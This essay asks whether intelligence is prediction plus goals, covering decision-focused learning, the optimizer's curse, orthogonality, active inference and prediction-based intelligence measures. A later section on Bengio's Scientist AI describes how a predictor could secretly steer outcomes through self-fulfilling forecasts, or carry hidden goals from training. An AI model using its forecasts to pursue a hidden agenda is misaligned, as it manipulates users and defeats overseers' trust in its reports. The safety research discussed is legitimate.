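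The block-pushing model still had room to improve where training data were sparse. Its success rate there rose from 80% to 89% after one pass, but later passes brought no further gain. Each test used only 50 attempts, so Cheung and He couldn't have detected improvements smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. Their results suggest that further gains in one-step accuracy are a poor guide to planning ability, but don't show that those gains are useless.

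### Training forecasts on the decisions they lead to

One response is to train a predictor on what its errors cost. Researchers call this decision-focused learning. The loss for each forecast is

cost of the option chosen using the forecast − cost of the best option in hindsight

so an error that doesn't change the choice costs nothing.

In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) describes a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, represented by a number x. A driver using the formula that best fits the data would switch routes at about x = 4, but the right point to switch is about x = 1. A formula that fits worse gives the right switching point. The most useful new data would come from days when x is near 1. When x is above 4, the right route is already clear, so more data would improve the forecasts but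 not the decisions.

This kind of training is difficult because a slight change to a forecast usually doesn't change the decision, but occasionally reverses it. The loss therefore often doesn't indicate which way to adjust the predictor, so researchers use smoother substitutes. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows how to take the usual adjustment for squared error and remove the parts that can't affect the decision.

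The SAHELI project (2020–2025), which aimed to improve the health of mothers and children, ran into this problem. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), the project's earlier method trained a model to predict how beneficiaries' behaviour would change, then used the predictions to decide whom to help. But the project wanted more people to keep listening to its messages, not accurate predictions for their own sake, so its researchers developed a version that trained the predictor directly on an estimate of how much listening the resulting decisions would produce.

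*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) showed that decision-focused training has an advantage when the model is too simple or otherwise unable to represent the truth, but that ordinary training can do better when the model is nearly right. Liu explains that the decision loss discards information. If someone forecasts a 90% chance of rain when the real chance is 40%, they would take an umbrella either way, but the error still contains information about the weather. A model that can represent the truth should learn from that error, but one that can't has to be wrong somewhere, so it is better for it to be wrong where its errors don't affect decisions.

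### The options that look best

Choosing creates a further need for accuracy. Suppose ten restaurants are equally good, and a diner estimates the quality of each. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so no individual estimate is biased. But the diner goes to the restaurant with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 1.5 on average, so the diner can expect to be disappointed. With 100 restaurants, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5 on average.

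Besides disappointing the diner, the errors can lead to a worse choice. If we add an eleventh restaurant that the diner knows well and that is better than the others by 1, the diner will choose it only when none of the ten errors is above 1. The chance of that is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so the diner goes somewhere worse the other 82% of the time.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in the journal *Management Science* over a decade. All but two used a model fitted to data to estimate the benefits of a decision rule, a method that tends to exaggerate those benefits.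 They found, in theory and in simulations of matching refugees to places, that the exaggeration could be large even when the usual justifications for the method held.

A good enough predictor can avoid the curse. If the restaurants' true quality varies about as much as the errors in the estimates, the diner should move each estimate halfway towards the average. The forecast for the chosen restaurant will then be right on average. But the diner has to know how much restaurants vary and how unreliable the estimates are, which takes more knowledge about the world.

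Planning makes the problem worse, because an agent that compares thousands of plans has thousands of chances to find one that looks good only because of a prediction error. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner uses its model to make predictions about the situations its possible actions would lead to, which are often unlike anything in the training data. The model's average error on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy in those situations.

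MuZero partly avoids these situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 to 30 trained agents in each of three environments and found that the less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the reward. MuZero's suggested moves usually keep its search close to what it already does. Without these suggestions, and with only the model to evaluate plans, planning worked to some degree for balancing a pole but failed completely for landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

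An agent therefore most needs accurate predictions about the situations its choices lead to, including choices it considers but doesn't make. Lambert and colleagues improved pole balancing when data was limited by giving more weight to situations near the best path. But when they trained models only on situations very close to that path, performance fell because the models predicted poorly once the cart strayed from it.

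### How does an agent know what is relevant?

Critics can object that the term "goal-relevant" leaves unexplained how someone works out what matters in a situation. Once someone knows what matters, predicting it may be fairly easy, and working out what matters may be most of what we mean by intelligence.

This is a version of the frame problem. As *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it as a technical question about how a program could efficiently represent everything that an action doesn't change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened it with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot that considers the side effects of its actions. The bomb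 goes off when this robot has just deduced that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues call the missing ability "relevance realization". *Realize What Matters* (2026) summarizes their view that what is relevant depends on the task and that people discover it by interacting with their surroundings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values act as "relevance filters", since animals notice dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the neutral background. If so, goals help determine what a predictor predicts, as well as ranking the outcomes it supplies.

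The best reply is that an agent can learn what is relevant from the consequences of its actions, as *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes. MuZero shows that this can work. Nobody told it which features of a Go position matter, but it kept whatever helped it predict rewards, results and good moves, so it learned relevance by learning to predict. Such an agent can also avoid the third robot's mistake, because a trained network doesn't list the facts it has learned to ignore.

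But MuZero had an enormous number of games to learn from, while Dennett's robot has only one encounter with a bomb. An agent can learn from consequences only about events it has experienced, which is why the model trained on few examples of a key being picked up never learned about keys. Wang and colleagues also tried, without success, to estimate from data which features were relevant, instead of using their knowledge of the task.

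What an agent learns this way may also stop being useful when its goal changes. Here is how the two forecasters compare if the cost of getting wet changes but their forecasts stay the same:

| Cost of getting wet | Carry the umbrella above | Average loss with X | Average loss with Y | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

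Y is better for the original goal and worse for both of the others. Squared error measures how well a forecaster would do on average across all such goals. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying the umbrella is a loss of t, so that the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above t. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the forecast leads to the wrong choice only when t is between p and q, and the mistake increases the expected loss by the difference between p and t. If t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average increase is (p − q)²/2. So overall accuracy matters for an agent that might have any of these goals.

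Grimm and colleagues proved something similar about world models. As an agent has to handle more ways of acting and more value functions, fewer models are value equivalent to the true environment, until only the true model remains. An agent with more varied goals can therefore leave less out of its model. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a model contains 40,000 probabilities. If the agent has to evaluate every action, each value function that isn't a linear combination of earlier ones removes about 400 degrees of freedom, so after 100 of them the model has to be exactly right.

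*Omnipredictors* (2021) describes a way to reduce this burden by training one predictor for many possible goals. Each user treats its forecasts as true probabilities, weighs the outcomes by their own goal, and does about as well as they would with the best rule from some chosen set. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that a perfect predictor would do this for every goal, but is usually out of reach. An omnipredictor is easier to achieve because it only has to match the rules in the set. But someone must first choose what it predicts. A predictor of rain still works when people change how much they mind the rain, but a person who develops hay fever needs to know about pollen. An agent whose goals change like this must either have already learned more about the world than its old goals required, or learn what its new goals require.

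## Are goals separate from prediction, or a kind of prediction?

In the formula "prediction plus goals", the goal comes from outside the predictor. For example, a person who develops hay fever starts to care about pollen, and no forecast, however accurate, could have made them care. But some neuroscientists think that a goal is a kind of prediction, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires pursuing goals. If either view is right, the formula may need changing.

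### Same forecasts, different destinations

David Hume made the classic distinction between goals and prediction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but only the passions give anyone an end to pursue. He even said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Philosophers now usually describe this as a distinction between beliefs and desires, of which only beliefs can be true or false.

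The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement similarly argues that as minds get better at predicting, their forecasts converge, but their goals need not. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. They could agree on every fact about pizza and still order different ones. Some steering skills are useful whatever the goal, just as a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they want to go, but those skills don't determine the goal.

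Some beliefs seem to be about what to pursue, which is a problem for Hume. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may stop wanting to eat it. If a desire is just a belief that something would be good, two good enough predictors might converge on the same goals too.

David Lewis argued against this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988). To illustrate his argument, suppose that how much Ann wants to visit her mother always equals her confidence that visiting would be good. At first she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will visit and, independently, a 50% chance that visiting would be good, so the four combinations are equally likely. Then she learns that at least one of the two is true. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and visiting would be good in two of them, so her confidence that it would be good rises to two thirds, and her desire rises with it. Next she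 learns that she will visit. That leaves two combinations, and her confidence drops to one half. But this news shouldn't change how much she wants to go, because she had already worked out the value of going by supposing that she went. So the desire and the belief can't always match. The proof isn't final, because philosophers who prefer a different version of decision theory can deny that the news should leave her desire unchanged, but it shows that turning desires into beliefs is harder than it looks.

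Nick Bostrom applied the division to artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a mind could lack whatever makes moral beliefs motivate people.

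Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that this notion of intelligence is narrow, because a mind with human-like general intelligence can also ask whether its goals are worth having. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a good enough predictor could foresee every conclusion people would reach about which goals are worthwhile and still not act on any of them, much as a historian can understand a religion thoroughly without converting. I see no reason why predicting those conclusions accurately would make a mind care about them. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't tell us which goals a particular upbringing or training method is likely to produce.

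### Expecting to be warm

Active inference, which Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, treats goals as predictions. Predictive processing describes perception as changing predictions to fit the senses. In active inference, an organism also acts to make its senses fit its predictions. To reach for a glass, the brain predicts what it would feel if the arm were already there. This prediction is false, but the brain gives little weight to the signals that the arm hasn't moved, and reflexes move the arm until what the brain feels matches the prediction. Similarly, an organism expects to be warm and fed, and acts to make that true.

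To choose between plans, the organism compares their expected free energy, G, and takes the plan with the lowest:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here π is a plan, o is what the organism would observe, and s is the hidden state of the world. Q stands for the organism's forecasts, and E averages over what it forecasts under the plan. P(o) is how strongly a creature of its kind expects to observe o in the first place, so the first term is large for plans that lead to observations it doesn't expect, such as being cold. D measures how far an observation would change the organism's beliefs about the hidden state. A good plan leads to observations that the organism expects for itself and that teach it something about the hidden state.

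Suppose a walker in winter expects to be warm with a probability of 90% and cold with a probability of 10%. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and being cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits. If the walker stays outside, they will certainly be cold and learn nothing, so the total is 3.32. A nearby hut has a fire half the time. Going in has an average surprise of 1.74 bits, but the walker learns whether there is a fire, which is one bit of information. Subtracting that bit gives a total of 0.74. A second hut also offers an even chance of warmth, but its heater switches on and off at random, so there is nothing to learn and the total stays at 1.74. The walker goes to the first hut because it has the lowest total.

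The theory is attractive partly because it measures comfort and curiosity on the same scale. But Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that the curiosity term doesn't follow from simply extending the theory's account of perception into the future.

The bigger problem is that the formula contains two sets of probabilities, and only Q consists of forecasts in the ordinary sense. P can encode any utility function over a list of outcomes, if each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the umbrella example, staying dry with free hands was a loss of 0, carrying the umbrella a loss of 1, and getting wet a loss of 10, so P must be in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/1,024. If P were a forecast, this person would expect to be out with dry clothes and free hands on two days in three. Yet if they know only that it rains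 on 30% of days, they carry the umbrella every day and never have free hands. P is a bad forecast, but it represents their goal exactly, because the first term of G leads to the same choices as the original losses.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

If brains work to avoid surprise, people would seem to do best by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, since nothing in it would surprise them. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark answered this objection by arguing that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. A creature adapted to caves might stay in such a room, but people have evolved to expect food, light and company, so being there would surprise them, and more so as they got hungry.

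The mathematics of this reply works. Being cold carries 3.32 bits of surprise for the winter walker, however steady and predictable the cold is. But critics think that "expect" has changed its meaning. Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that accounts of how a brain could get its motivation from predictions either conflict with the evidence or demand too much computation. He thought the general principle might escape the problem, but only as an idealization that isn't literally true of real organisms. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), objected that such replies bring desires back under another name and make the theory too easy to confirm. If a partygoer dances because she expected to dance, and a hermit sits in a cave because he expected to, no way of life could count against the theory.

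Someone locked in a dark room for a week without food should increasingly doubt that a meal is coming, but they will want one more and more. Elizabeth Anscombe described the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective should change the notes. Even if we call the desire for a meal an expectation of being fed, it works like the shopping list.

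*Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark's reply to Sun and Firestone, describes organisms as having optimistic expectations that they act to fulfil. This is a fair description of much behaviour, but accuracy isn't the purpose of an expectation that is optimistic by design.

The online essay *ACI 9 what is intelligence* proposes instead that an agent predicts the right thing to do from examples of the right thing. On this account, people leave dark rooms because nearly all their examples, from their own lives and from evolution, are of creatures that left. Those that stayed and starved passed on no memories. This is closer to ordinary prediction, since an agent could be wrong about what the examples have in common. But the agent needs examples that already count as right, and survival selected those before the agent predicted anything.

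### Can a predictor do without goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares separate goals from prediction in theory but doubt that anyone can separate them in practice. Their example of the physicist who needs stronger magnets suggests that a good predictor has to choose experiments and lines of thought, and that choosing them well takes planning, which they count as steering. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement therefore rejects the idea of a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

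This argument is convincing about the process that produces good predictions, but less so about the finished predictor. A printed tide table predicts high water for a year ahead without planning anything, because people made the observations and calculations in advance.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants to build a far more general system that also leaves decisions to others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, favouring those that are short and fit the data, as Solomonoff's predictor does. A neural network, the "inference machine", then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If one theory gives a drug a 40% chance of harming a patient and an equally good theory gives it no chance, the answer should be 20%.

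Bengio and colleagues name three ingredients of agency: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. In their proposed Scientist AI, they keep the intelligence, restrict the ways of acting and try to eliminate the goals. They define having a goal as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this standard, a classifier trained on the log score has no goal, but one trained to give mistakes about cats twice the weight of mistakes about dogs does. The Scientist AI keeps no memory from one question to the next. It also treats a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, so it would try to explain a sentence describing a plan to deceive rather than imitate it.

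In this design, the system would also suggest the experiments likely to reveal most about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives a lamp a 90% chance of lighting and the other gives it 10%, trying the lamp yields an expected 0.53 bits or so of information about which theory is right. If both give it 70%, trying it yields none. This is the same kind of quantity as the second term of expected free energy, but here the system uses it to rank suggestions for people to consider.

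The 2025 paper also warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. This supports the sufficiency claim, because the user would be making an agent by adding a goal to a predictor.

### What has come of the proposal

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero's published work has been mainly theoretical, though its *Research* page describes an experiment in which existing language models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. That experiment did not test the Scientist AI design. In September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million, LawZero (2026) described the system as "being developed".

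The main theoretical advance is an argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to use a fixed body of data, so that nothing that happens because of the predictor's answers ever counts for or against it. They call this consequence-invariant training. Their theorem can be written as

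chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and harming users takes 100 misjudgements for each of 100 people. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors could easily be correlated. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, might cause thousands of them. The proof takes only a few lines, and the safety argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, which they argue for but haven't measured. LawZero's *An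 AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but this is still a hypothesis.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also concede part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A competitive system may have to search databases, run simulations and use other tools. They assign these jobs to separate code that people can inspect. If a trained component chooses the tools, it should be judged by whether it improves the predictions, not by whether it changes the world. Another trained component, the "Explainer", proposes statements worth considering before the predictor answers a hard question. These components steer towards accuracy. The design may show that steering can happen outside the predictor, but not that good prediction is possible without steering.

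### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can end up steering the world, because forecasts affect what people do. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They distinguished two kinds of success. A "stable" predictor is the best one for the world that its own use brings about, so retraining it on new data wouldn't change it. An "optimal" predictor has the lowest error when each candidate is judged in the world that it would create:

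error of a predictor θ = average loss of θ on the data that arise when people use θ

The two can differ, because an optimal predictor may achieve its low error partly by creating a world that is easy to predict.

Suppose a famous forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 1%, savers stay calm and the bank fails 1% of the time. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it is 50%, enough of them withdraw that the bank fails half the time. All three forecasts are honest, but the average log score is −1 for a forecast of 50% and −0.08 for either of the others. A forecaster who wants a high score will therefore publish 1% or 99%, and has no reason based on the score to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank safe. This is an exception to the rule that good predictors converge, since two perfect forecasters could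 choose opposite forecasts and both be right.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of how correct forecasts could serve a hidden goal. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and any forecast that puts the chance of a rise between 25% and 75% makes itself true. If a predictor says 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10, it will steer the number towards 10, although every forecast is correct. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to treat the two sides of zero as mirror images. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards zero.

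One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but the forecast may be wrong for a world in which people do see it. The 2026 design instead predicts the effects of releasing an answer. If several forecasts would each come true if released, separate code chooses between them using a rule written by people, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, that rule would select 1%. The rule is a goal that people had to supply, because accuracy alone doesn't favor saving the bank over ruining it.

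### What becomes of "prediction plus goals"?

If goals are separate from prediction, the formula "prediction plus goals" needs no change. We can then infer little about what something will try to do from how well it predicts, so we have to find out its goals in some other way.

Active inference treats goals as predictions, but it still needs both Q, which should change to fit the world, and P, which leads the organism to change the world. Shortening "prediction plus goals" to "prediction" is therefore mostly a change of vocabulary, though the theory may still be right about how brains store goals and turn them into movement.

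Yudkowsky and Soares's argument adds a second goal to the formula. Besides whatever the agent wants, something has to pursue accuracy, whether it is the agent, the code around it or the people who run its experiments. This is compatible with the sufficiency claim, which starts with a predictor that is already accurate, but it is harder to reconcile with the identity claim. Two scientists may predict equally well today, but if one is better at choosing experiments, she will probably predict better next year, and most people would already call her more intelligent.

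## Can intelligence be measured by scoring predictions?

If intelligence is just accurate prediction, then ranking people, animals or machines by how accurately they predict should give the same order as ranking them by intelligence. Psychologists have compared the two rankings in people, using IQ and similar tests to measure intelligence. Computer scientists have tried to build a single scale for people, animals and programs.

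### How long will you live?

The economist Chris Dawson compared IQ with forecasting accuracy in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), using data on 3,946 people over 50 from a survey representative of England. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them to estimate their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, which give the chances for the population as a whole. The lowest 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as the highest 2.5%, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each extra standard deviation of IQ, or about 15 points. The two figures are consistent, because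 the extreme groups are about four standard deviations apart and four successive 20% reductions would leave errors about 41% as large (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

People with low IQs erred towards both optimism and pessimism, whereas Dawson had thought they might be too optimistic. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next.

A link like this could arise even if intelligence didn't improve predictions. A comfortable childhood, for example, might raise both a person's IQ and their knowledge of how long people live. Dawson therefore used Mendelian randomization. Children inherit a random selection of each parent's genes, so genes linked to IQ work a little like a lottery that gives some people a higher IQ. He combined each person's IQ-linked variants into a score and found that people whose genes favoured a higher IQ made smaller errors. Scores based on genes linked to education gave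 a similar but weaker result.

This makes it more likely that intelligence itself improves the forecasts, but the method has two weaknesses. It assumes that the genes affect forecasts only through intelligence, which would be false if some of them also made people more interested in health. Genes are also randomly assigned only among siblings. Between families, a person's genes are correlated with their parents' genes, and so with the home their parents made. Dawson adjusted for the parents' socioeconomic position, which deals with part of this problem.

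A bigger limitation is that Dawson compared people's answers with life tables, not with how long they lived. Suppose the tables give a 65-year-old woman a 60% chance of reaching 85, but she has a bad heart and says 30%. Her answer counts as a 30-point error, though it may be the better forecast. Dawson adjusted for health, lifestyle and genes linked to long life, but only where the survey had recorded them. The study therefore shows that people with higher IQs come closer to the official statistics on one question. This is good evidence about their grasp of probability, but it is not a test of predictive accuracy in general.

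Dawson is also studying what people do with these forecasts. He told Dolan that early evidence links expecting to live longer with saving more for retirement among people with high IQs, but not among people with low IQs. If further evidence confirms this, it would be a real example of Chen's case, in which two people foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, and IQ tests would be measuring the ability to use predictions as well as to make them. Another explanation is that people with lower IQs tend to earn less, so some may have no money left to save.

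### What makes a good forecaster

Forecasting tournaments score people's predictions against what happened. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers in a two-year tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The researchers graded the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53, and the average volunteer scored 0.30.

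Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions, and the gap between the two groups lasted through the remaining 174. People who were good at one type of question, or one region of the world, also tended to be good at others. So there seems to be a general forecasting ability, at least for world politics, much as there is a general ability behind different mental tests.

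But the two abilities overlap only a little. The table shows how strongly each factor went with accuracy. (A correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for.)

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
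| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |
| All seven together | 0.64 | 41% |

The separate shares add up to more than 41% because the factors overlap. For instance, more intelligent forecasters updated more often, which accounts for part of their advantage.

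Intelligence alone leaves about 95% of the differences unexplained. This figure is too high for the general population, because the volunteers were unusually able and a correlation shrinks when everyone in a sample is fairly similar. They averaged 8.6 out of 12 on a short test of abstract reasoning, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. If intelligence varied twice as much in the general population as it did among the volunteers, the correlation would be about 0.41 instead of 0.22, and intelligence would explain 17% of the differences, leaving 83% unexplained.

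Practice seems to weaken the link further. The correlation between reasoning test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

Defenders of the identity claim can fairly object that a tournament is the wrong test, because it measures knowledge and effort as well as how well people reason from given evidence. Someone who never reads the news will forecast Greek debt badly, however clever they are. Frequent updating was the best sign of a good forecaster largely because each update used new evidence, and its effect disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts. The reasoning test gives everyone the same evidence, an array of figures with one missing, and the person has to work out from the pattern which figure belongs in the gap. This is a kind of prediction, and of all the intelligence tests in the study it had the highest correlation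 with forecasting accuracy, at 0.23. But this defence changes the claim, because it redefines intelligence as the ability to predict well from given evidence, which is only one of many things that actual accuracy depends on.

Later researchers have used the connection to find good forecasters in advance. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) points out that some mental tests are good at revealing who has no skill, while others are better at separating excellent forecasters from good ones. Its procedure chooses each person's next test based on their results so far. In two groups of forecasters, it estimated skill accurately and took less time than giving everyone every test. This helps an employer who needs forecasters, but tests chosen because they predict forecasting skill can't show that forecasting skill is intelligence.

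### One scale for every mind

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments too, but a tournament about world politics couldn't compare a pigeon with a chess program. David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, has proposed a scale that could compare them. He described a first version in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) and a later one in *P* (2025). He hypothesizes that prediction is the most important component of intelligence, so measuring how well something predicts is enough to measure its intelligence.

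A dog can't be expected to predict colours it can't see, so Gamez grades each agent on how well it predicts its own future inputs and other internal states. In the 2021 version, the grade for one prediction is

match = 1 − √[½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

where pᵢ is the probability the agent gave to outcome i and qᵢ is the true probability. The match is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The agent's score in one environment is then

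score = (K / L) × sum of all its matches

Here L is the length of the agent's predictions written out in full, and K is their length after compression. The ratio K/L stops an agent from earning a high score with trivial predictions. An agent that says "heads, 50%" before every coin toss is always right, but its predictions compress to almost nothing, so K/L is tiny. Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the predictions. No program can compute this length in general, so Gamez uses ordinary compression instead.

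To combine scores from several environments, he adds them and multiplies the total by the ratio of the complexity of all the environments taken together to the sum of their separate complexities. Two nearly identical mazes are hardly more complex together than one is alone, so the multiplier is about ½ and the agent gets credit for one maze. For two very different environments, the multiplier is close to 1.

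An agent can earn points on this scale by guessing, as in a multiple-choice exam. If there is certainly a wall ahead, an agent that gives "wall" and "no wall" equal chances gets a match of 0.46. Gamez suggested subtracting the score a guesser would get, so that the guesser would end up with 0 and a perfect predictor with 0.54. But an agent that was certain there was no wall would get −0.46, and Gamez concedes that negative intelligence is an awkward idea.

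He tried the 2021 version on a simulated agent in a maze. The agent sensed the squares around it and used its experience to predict what it would sense after each turn or step. Its score rose as it explored. The 2025 work again used an agent in a maze, and added an agent that predicts series of data over time. Both experiments tested whether the measure is practical to calculate, and it is for agents this simple. They did not test whether agents with higher scores are more intelligent by some other standard, which the identity claim depends on.

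The formula also needs the true probabilities. For the maze, Gamez found them by switching off the agent's learning and having it try every movement in every square. Nobody can do this for the weather, where there is only one outcome to compare with the forecast. If an observer assigned that outcome a probability of 1, the measure would reward exaggeration. When the chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who said 80% would average a match of 0.59, while one who always claimed to be certain of rain would average 0.80. The log score doesn't have this fault, so it would be a better basis for such a scale outside the laboratory.

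Legg and Hutter's formula has the same general shape, but it adds up rewards instead of accurate predictions:

intelligence of agent π = Σμ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

For every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Legg and Hutter therefore give an environment with a 10-bit description 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the formula ranks simple learning agents sensibly but is only a theoretical definition and can't be applied directly to real agents.

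The two scales treat complexity in opposite ways. Legg and Hutter give most weight to simple environments, while Gamez gives more credit for predictions that are hard to compress. An agent that has mastered only simple environments could therefore beat one that has mastered only complex environments on the first scale and lose to it on the second, even if accuracy and reward were perfectly correlated. A disagreement between the scales wouldn't by itself refute the identity claim. A fair test would need to give the environments the same weights in both.

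Gamez thinks reward is the wrong thing to measure. He imagines two agents that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. Measuring rewards makes the strong one look more intelligent. This is a problem for comparing real animals by what they achieve, but much less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so its muscles count as part of the environment. Two agents with the same rule get the same score in every environment, including one in which they are weak.

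His own scale has a similar problem with the senses. He accepts that an agent with more sensors tends to score higher, because fewer events surprise it. By that standard, people become less intelligent when they put on a blindfold. He also considers a program that fills its memory with counters, each going up by 1 at every step, and predicts them all perfectly. He suggests giving less weight to states that have little connection with the outside world. But a prediction can be connected to the outside world and still be useless. An agent that perfectly predicts the flicker of every leaf outside its window would score well, though hardly any goal depends on leaves. A measure based on reward gives no credit for such predictions, which is a strong reason to prefer it as the standard and to treat accuracy as a possible explanation of success.

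### Skill or the speed of learning?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high level of skill shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill through enough practice or by building in the answers. The chess network that learned from 15 billion of Stockfish's estimates plays far better than a child who has played 50 games, but the child may be making much better use of each game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure is roughly the ratio of how far a system goes beyond what it has been shown to how much prior knowledge and experience it needed, averaged over many tasks. Chen treats learning efficiency as one of the main rivals to the predictive definition.

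Gamez calls the score itself "crystallized" intelligence and the rate at which it rises as the agent learns "fluid" intelligence. Psychologists use these terms for stored knowledge and the ability to handle new problems. But the rate also depends on how much is left to learn. Once an agent has mastered its maze, its score stops rising and its measured fluid intelligence falls to zero, even if it could learn another maze just as quickly.

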